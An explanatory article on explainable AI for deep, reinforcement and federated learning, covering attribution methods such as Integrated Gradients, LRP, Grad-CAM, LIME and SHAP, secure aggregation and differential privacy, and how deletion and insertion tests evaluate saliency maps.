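# Explainable AI for deep learning, reinforcement learning and federated learning: methods and difficulties

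## What is an explanation, and how do the three ways of training differ?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the set of methods that show people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Such a model is a function that a computer fits to data, rather than a set of rules written by a programmer, and most modern models are too large for anyone to read. The demand for explanations is older than these models. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace it to early work on expert systems and Bayesian networks. Developers want explanations to find faults, users want them to judge how far to rely on a system, and companies want them to show that they have followed the law. The legal motive seems weak in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what their explanations were for. More than half named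 debugging and more than half named trust, but only 8.8% named compliance with regulations.

Most XAI methods suit a simple case with one finished model, one decision to explain, and an analyst who can look at the data. Deep learning, reinforcement learning and federated learning each depart from that case in a different way.

### What counts as an explanation

In its draft technical specification, ISO (2025) defines an explanation as a rationale or justification in a form that people can understand. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information that would suffice for the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the applicant also has heavy debts. The postcode is the rationale, and the debts may justify the refusal. Under the draft's definition, either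 can serve as an explanation.

A local explanation covers a single output, such as one refusal. A global explanation covers how the model works in general, for instance by listing the features that drive its outputs. Many local explanations are attributions, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, these scores can form a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map.

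Explanations also differ in where they come from. An analyst computes a post hoc explanation after training for a model that nobody can read directly. A model that is interpretable by design, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, is its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use only readable models, because explaining opaque ones perpetuates bad practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues, Rudin among them, still prefer readable models where feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of many modern models, including large language models. Post hoc methods are often the only option for those models.

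The label "interpretable" also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat it as a claim that a model's developers have yet to prove. Their example is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight the words of its input. Some researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

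Such experiments test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

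A faithful explanation can also be implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, calls a pneumonia heatmap plausible when it highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of disease. If a classifier relies on marks at the edge of the film, a faithful heatmap will highlight the edge and look wrong to the radiologist, even though it accurately shows the model's flaw.

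An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's computation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they propose measuring faithfulness by degree. Even a highly faithful explanation may not be useful to the person who receives it. A rejected loan applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to someone ten years younger cannot act on that information.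 Researchers have been slow to define what explanations should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining any goal of explanation.

### Deep learning: layers, weights and gradients

Deep learning trains a neural network, a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 0.5 and 1, weights 2 and −3, and a bias of 1, a unit computes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and, with ReLU, outputs 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

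McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, used a small network of this kind to recognise handwritten digits. Each image of 28 by 28 pixels supplies 784 inputs, which feed two layers of 200 units and then ten outputs, one per digit. The first layer has 157,000 weights and biases, the second has 40,200 and the output layer has 2,010, for a total of 199,210.

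Training sets these numbers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. For example, if a model has one weight w and loss (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 1 is −4, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. In a deep network, backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the error at the output back through the layers.

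This procedure does not favour weights whose meaning a person could name. An analyst can print out all 199,210 parameters and still not know why the network classified a 4 as a 9. ISO's draft states that interpretability requires more than access, and that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. The analyst's question is at least well defined, with one input, one output and, for a labelled example, a known right answer.

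### Reinforcement learning: acting for later reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting, without being told which action was right. The standard model is the Markov decision process. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it as $(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching each next state, the expected rewards, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state, which consists of features such as a vehicle's speed, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a single number, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

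The agent's aim is to collect a high return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

If γ is 0.9 and the episode ends after three more rewards of 0, 0 and 10, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, either by picking one action or by assigning a probability to each. A value function estimates the expected return. $v^\pi(s)$ is the estimate when the agent follows the policy from state s, and $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the estimate when it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

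Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, improves its estimates Q of these action values after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, γ is 0.9 and the step size α is 0.5. The reward plus the discounted future value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate moves halfway from 2 to 10, to 6. In large problems a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and the agent then also has the unreadable weights of deep learning.

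*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) applies the usual vocabulary to agents. A local explanation accounts for one choice of action, a global explanation accounts for the whole policy, and a policy in the form of rules is interpretable by design. These terms fit agents less well than they seem to. A chess program that gives up a rook may benefit only twenty moves later, and only because of how it plays in between. No label marks the sacrifice as correct, and the board position at that moment only partly explains it.

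### Federated learning: training without pooling the data

Federated learning changes where the training happens. McMahan and colleagues proposed it for phones, whose owners might not want to upload their photographs and messages. Each participant, or client, keeps its data and sends only model updates to a central server. A round of their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), begins when the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current weights. Each client runs gradient descent from those weights on its own data, often for many steps, and returns the result. The server then averages what comes back, in proportion to the number of examples each client holds:

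$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \, w^k_{t+1}$$

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have 100, 300 and 600 patient records and share a model with a single weight, which starts at 1.0. After local training, A returns 2.0, B returns 1.2 and C returns 0.6. Averaging these values in proportion to record counts gives a new global weight of 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.92. The weight fell even though two of the three hospitals raised it, because C has most of the records. All three hospitals now use a model that none of them produced from its own data alone.

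Averaging weights in this way can fail badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers from different random starting weights, and averages of the two performed poorly. When both started from the same random weights and trained on different images, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg benefits from this because the models in each round start from the same weights.

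The mathematics is simplest when each client's data are a random sample of the whole (independent and identically distributed, or IID). Real client data are usually non-IID, because a phone holds one person's messages and a children's hospital treats children. To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the digit images by label and divided them so that most of the 100 clients had only two digits. With ten clients per round, the small network described above took 664 rounds to reach 97% accuracy, compared with 87 on shuffled data. Uneven data do not always slow training. On the plays of Shakespeare, with one client per speaking role, their best setting needed 41 rounds on the natural split and 192 on a balanced, shuffled one. They suspect that much of this speedup came from the few roles with a great many lines.

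*Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) distinguishes cross-device training, with many small and unreliable clients, from cross-silo training, where a few institutions with large datasets all take part in every update. In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same features for different people, like hospitals that run the same blood tests on their own patients. In vertical federated learning, they hold different features of the same people, as when a clinic has the diagnoses and a bank has the incomes. FedAvg fits the horizontal case, but in the vertical case no client has a complete input, so none can run the whole model alone. Tunduny and Shibwabo (2026), in *Explainable AI Approaches in Federated Learning*, found the horizontal form in 17 of the 26 studies they reviewed and the vertical form in eight.

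#### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Federated learning can leak private data even when the data stay on the user's device. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient for that weight is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who sees a single phone's update can list the words its user typed. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates and gives the server only their sum, which is all it needs. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the two cancel in the sum. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit so that every masked value looks random.

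The three hospitals can do this with their weights multiplied by their record counts. These products are 200 for A, 360 for B and 360 for C. In this example, the arithmetic wraps at 1,000, and A and B agree on 250, A and C on 400, and B and C on 700. A sends 200 + 250 + 400 = 850. B sends 360 − 250 + 700 = 810. C sends 360 − 400 − 700 = −740, which wraps to 260. The server's total of 1,920 wraps to 920, and dividing that by the hospitals' 1,000 records gives 0.92 again.

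If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore share pieces of their secrets in advance so that the others can rebuild the missing masks. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that this creates a new vulnerability, because the server may mistake a slow client for one that has dropped out, have its masks rebuilt, and then receive the late update unprotected. A second, private mask on each update removes this vulnerability. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks as a major bottleneck when there are many users.

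The sum itself remains visible, and it can expose someone, for example when only one client ever typed a certain name. Differential privacy limits that exposure. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set O of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ near zero, one person's participation can raise the probability of any result by about 10% at most. Engineers usually achieve this by capping the size of each client's update and adding random noise. Adding more noise increases privacy but usually makes the model less accurate.

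Better engineering can reduce that trade-off. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, trained an English model for Google's phone keyboard with about a third of the privacy budget of the model then in production (a smaller budget means a stronger privacy guarantee), and users typed just as fast. Unlike in textbook federated learning, phones upload the training examples themselves, encrypted, to secure server hardware that can decrypt them only for programs on a public list. Google had already redefined federated learning in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) by its privacy principles instead of by which machine does the computing. Even with the examples on a server, the person who runs the training still cannot look at them.

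### Dividing the credit: the Shapley value

An attribution has to divide credit among features that act together, and one formula for doing so recurs in all three settings. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for cooperative games. Let F be the set of players and v(C) the payoff that a group C of them can secure. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|! \, (|F| - |C| - 1)!}{|F|!} \, \big( v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \big)$$

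The large bracket is what player i adds by joining the group C. The fraction is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average contribution over all orders.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats, in which parties A and B have 49 each and party C has 2. A vote needs a majority, so the value v of a group of parties is 1 if the group can pass a vote and 0 otherwise. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can. Party A adds nothing by joining an empty group, or by joining B and C together, which already have 51 votes. It adds 1 by joining B alone or C alone, and each of those cases has weight 1/6, so A's Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for each of the other two parties, so the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as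 each party with 49.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions together. The values add up to the whole payoff minus what the empty group gets. Players who contribute equally to every group receive equal values. A player who never adds anything receives zero. If two games are combined, each player's values combine in the same way.

For a model, the features of an input are the players and the prediction is the payoff. If a model predicts a film's rating from its genre, length and cast, then v({genre, cast}) is the rating it predicts without knowing the length. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an analyst must fill the gap, commonly with values from a sample of background data, and the choice of sample affects the scores. The number of possible groups of features doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation is impractical for an image of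 784 pixels, and practical methods estimate the scores instead.

The formula applies however the model was trained, but the inputs available to an analyst depend on the training method. When a neural network controls an agent or learns from many clients, it combines the difficulties of deep learning with those of reinforcement learning or federated learning.

| Way of training | What the model learns from | What the explainer loses |
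|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Examples, usually with known answers | Readable parts: the model is a mass of weights without names |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards that may arrive long after the action | The single decision with a known right answer |
| Federated learning | Examples spread over many clients | Access to the data |

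## How is a deep network's output traced to its inputs?

The simplest attribution method for a deep network reuses backpropagation to compute how an output depends on each input. In a linear model, analysts multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to a feature takes the place of the coefficient. One forward pass and one backward pass give a score for every pixel of an image, so plain gradients require about the least computation of any attribution method.

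### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can mislead when a network already has all the evidence it needs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient-based method gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. In image networks, the same flatness can make gradient maps highlight irrelevant parts of the picture.

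Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The analyst moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

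In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5, and x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0). With many features, the attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

Computers approximate the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, and an analyst can check the total and add steps if the error is too large. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient, but it requires no change to the network. It has exposed faults such as one in a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, where the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question. In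 a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. A black image suits an object recogniser because it contains no objects and scores near zero for every label. A near-zero score alone is not enough. Someone can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the alteration. A black baseline also gives no credit to black pixels in the input, because $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 for them, even when they belong to a black cat that the network has recognised. For text, the usual baseline replaces each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with zeros, which correspond to no word.

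### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients treats the network as a single function. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead divide the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then divide each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) thus replaces one hard problem, dividing credit across many non-linear layers, with many small ones. If unit k has relevance $R_k$, the share that passes to unit i below it is

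$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit i and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that connects it to k. A unit's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and a negative score marks evidence against the output. The rule uses no derivatives, so it also works for units whose activation function has none.

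LRP takes about as long as a plain gradient, one forward and one backward pass, but someone has to choose the rules, because Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that allow more than one solution. The formula gives very large shares when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel. If they are 4 and −3.9 and the unit's relevance is 1, the shares are 40 and −39. A common fix adds a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 3.6 and −3.5, but they now add up to 0.09 instead of 1, so most of the relevance is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this fix in the final layer of a tissue classifier and a different rule in the convolutional layers.

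Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP scores can depend on how a network is wired. They built two small networks that give the same output for every input. For positive inputs, both compute max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂), so at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both output 1. In one network, the last unit receives 3 and −1 and has a bias of −1. LRP divides the output of 1 in proportion to 3 and −1, which gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5. In the other network, an earlier unit has already subtracted 1 from x₁, so the last unit receives 2 and −1, and the scores become 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. An engineer studying one network's internal steps may accept such differences, but they are harder to defend to a loan applicant, whose explanation would depend on which of two equivalent networks the bank had trained.

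### Grad-CAM

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, pixel-level gradient maps look almost the same whether they explain the "cat" score or the "dog" score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed this for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and still record where those patterns appear.

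Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. It takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$ and averages these over the map's Z cells to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

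Suppose a network has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for "cat". At a location where the maps have values of 4 and 5, the heatmap shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Where the values are 1 and 5, the total is −0.5, and the heatmap shows 0 because negative totals are set to 0.

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. To test its maps, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region and compared it with the object's true position. On a standard set of photographs, 56.5% of the results were wrong, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network mislabelled. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. For the network in this test, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, enough to locate a cat but not to show which details led the network to label it a "tiger cat". Multiplying the map by a pixel-level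 gradient map brings out the stripes and pointed ears.

### LIME and SHAP

Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM all require access to the network's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which only requires running the model. To explain an image, LIME divides it into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random selections of patches, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches remain, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, in this case only for inputs close to the original image. Its weights are the attribution, and the analyst limits how many can be nonzero, so the reader sees perhaps ten patches instead of thousands of pixels.

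LIME takes longer when the model is slower to run. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but an image network took about ten minutes per prediction. The explanations can reveal flaws in an accurate model. One text classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers.

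LIME can explain an output only in terms of the pieces of the input it removes. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that rule, because no single patch is responsible for the label. A linear fit also fails where the model is strongly nonlinear close to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies further sources of uncertainty in the fitting, including LIME's random sampling of altered copies.

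Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, LRP and several other methods produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one score for each feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only scores that, in explanations of this form, add up with the starting value to the prediction and never fall for a feature when the model comes to rely more on it. They called these scores SHAP values. LIME can break these conditions because its designers chose its weights by rule of thumb.

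Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose method, keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. With M features, a copy that keeps s of them gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s} \, s \, (M-s)}$$

With four features, copies that keep one or three get a weight of 0.25, and copies that keep two get 0.125. The nearly empty and nearly complete copies get the most weight because they come closest to isolating a single feature. An exact answer requires $2^M$ copies, about a million for 20 features, so in practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components and passes them backwards through the layers. It is much faster but relies on rough assumptions, including that the features are independent.

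### What a missing feature means

LIME greys out a patch of the image, and Integrated Gradients starts from a black image. SHAP averages over the values an unknown feature might have taken, which leaves open how those values should depend on the known features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this problem using a model that returns its first input, f = x₁. The second input, x₂, is always a copy of x₁, and both are 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1).

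One option is to fill in an unknown feature independently, with values from the background data regardless of what is known. The other is to respect the correlation, so that anyone who knows x₂ = 1 also knows x₁ = 1. The two options give different expected predictions:

| Features known | Filled in independently | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
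| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, x₁ contributes 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never contributes anything, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. When the filling accounts for the correlation, whichever feature comes first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.25. Both pairs of values add up to 0.5 and satisfy all of Shapley's conditions. A feature that never contributes must get zero, but x₂ does contribute under the second method, because learning its value raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Shapley's theorem determines how to divide the credit once the table is filled in, but not how to fill it in.

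Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the second option, then assumed independence to make the calculation feasible. Janzing and colleagues argue that this simplification is actually the right definition, because an attribution concerns the model's computation, where changing one input leaves the others unchanged. In that computation, x₂ has no effect. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds the practical objection that the second option is highly sensitive to sparse data.

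Independent filling also has a weakness, because it runs the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1 in the example. In hospital records, it might combine an age of four with a history of two pregnancies. A deep network isn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be unreliable, but they still affect the scores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested both options on two tasks in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them, one by one, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling, because the other method attributed importance to features that the model barely used. For the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes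 measured in leukaemia patients. The attributions that respected correlation identified more of the 40, because the trained model used only some of the genes in correlated groups.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to learn about the model or about the world. This favours independent filling for a faithful account of a model, with a check on how far the filled-in inputs stray from real ones. The other option is still useful in audits. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths, body mass index still received credit because it correlates with features such as waist size. An auditor could use the same method to look for a protected attribute that a model never sees but can infer.

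### Attribution for language models

A prompt to a language model can hold thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and large images also have many inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, following even one order of arrival in the Shapley formula takes 10,000 runs of the network. Methods that work backwards from the output scale better because one backward pass scores every token, but they have to suit the architecture. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needs a dedicated rule for each type of layer in a transformer, the design behind most language models, and that early versions left out one of the transformer's two main components. A later version, which *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) adapts for forecasting, handles attention and normalisation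 layers in a single modified backward pass.

Outsiders cannot run a backward pass on a model whose weights are secret, so they have to remove parts of the prompt and see how the output changes. The simplest version deletes one passage at a time. *AttriBoT* (2024) makes this more than 300 times faster by reusing stored computations, scoring passages hierarchically, and using a smaller model in place of the large one. However, if two documents in the prompt both contain the answer, deleting either one alone changes little, so both may appear irrelevant.

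A classifier has one score to explain, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time and computes new probabilities for each token. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a translation system by explaining each output token separately, using 100 to 1,000 steps per token. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take 20,000 to 200,000 gradient computations and produce 200 separate attributions.

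*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a common shortcut that reduces the whole answer to one number. It keeps the original answer fixed, masks parts of the prompt, and measures the average log probability the model then assigns to the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and masking a sentence lowers the second to 0.1, the score drops from −0.16 to −1.20. The score doesn't show which token changed. It can also understate the role of the prompt, because each token of the fixed answer helps to predict the next. For example, once the first half of a name is given, the second half is likely whatever the prompt contains.

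Kang and colleagues focused mainly on interactions, where the effect of one word depends on another. In their example, the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words individually give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is positive only because "never" precedes it. Individual scores can also miss an interaction completely. If a model outputs 1 when two words are both present or both absent, and −1 when only one is present, the first word added lowers the output by 2 and the second raises it by 2. These changes average to a Shapley value of 0 for each word, even though deleting either word from the full sentence flips the output.

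Scoring groups of words solves this but takes much more computation. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five, and methods that list every group become impractical at around 20 features. SPEX can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. The pattern of changes in the output then identifies the important groups without a search through all of them. For 100 features, SPEX still needs around 20,000 runs of the model to explain one output.

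*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this computation to about a tenth. It builds on the observation that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX trains a set of small trees to imitate the language model on masked versions of one prompt, then identifies the important groups from the trees. The researchers tested it on four datasets, including two in which Llama models with eight billion parameters answered questions about passages of text. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs on new random masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit that scored each feature individually. Removing the features it picked out also changed the output over 20% more.

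Random masks, however, hide about half of a prompt on average, so the test measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on heavily masked text, which is another form of the missing-feature problem. For reviews and captioned images, a full-strength explanation needed about 200 terms, and Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that nobody can understand a prediction from hundreds of weights. Kang and colleagues also found that the groups from SPEX matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that this match is weak evidence that the interactions are right, because the annotators didn't record which items work together.

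## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is right?

Researchers use saliency maps because they don't already know which pixels a deep network relied on, so they have no right answer to check the maps against. Saeed and Omlin call this the biggest challenge for rigorous evaluation.

When people judge whether a map looks sensible, they are measuring its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A faithful map would highlight the road, so a test that compares maps with a box drawn around the car would give it a lower score. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by altering the input or the model and checking whether the outputs or the maps change as they should.

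### Deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed an objective measure of heatmap quality. If a map ranks the regions of an image correctly, destroying the top-ranked regions first should make the network's score fall quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues' version, the deletion curve, plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, and a smaller area under the curve means a better map.

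Suppose a network gives an image of four patches a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and two maps rank the patches differently. Removing the patches in each map's order might give these probabilities:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

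Map A wins because its first patch alone costs the network more than half its confidence. The last column is Samek and colleagues' measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drops from the original score:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. For map A the drops are 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.56. A higher AOPC is better, and researchers average it over many images. The insertion curve instead starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

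All these measures have to replace removed pixels with something, so they have the same missing-feature problem as the attribution methods they are supposed to judge. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that the replacement can create false evidence. For example, if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain grey canvas, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They chose blur for insertion because it leaves no sharp edges, but a constant colour for deletion because a good network can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

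This choice can decide which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the filling. They proved that this happens even in linear models. For example, if f = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so Integrated Gradients, which ranks x₂ first, scores better. If the test adds random noise to the features instead, noise in x₁ changes the output three times as much as the same noise in x₂, and the plain gradient scores better.

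Insertion gave more stable rankings, but because of a flaw in the test. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still unlike the network's training data, so the test favours whichever map makes the image resemble that data fastest. None of the existing fillings they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

A method can also score well because it resembles the test. *Value Zeroing*, a method for language models, scores a token by zeroing it and measuring the effect on the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that, in theory, no other method should beat Value Zeroing in a deletion test that measures the change in probability. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024), SHAPE, an explanation method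 designed to fool such tests, beat Grad-CAM on a picture of a rooster, with a deletion area 77% smaller and an insertion area almost 50% larger.

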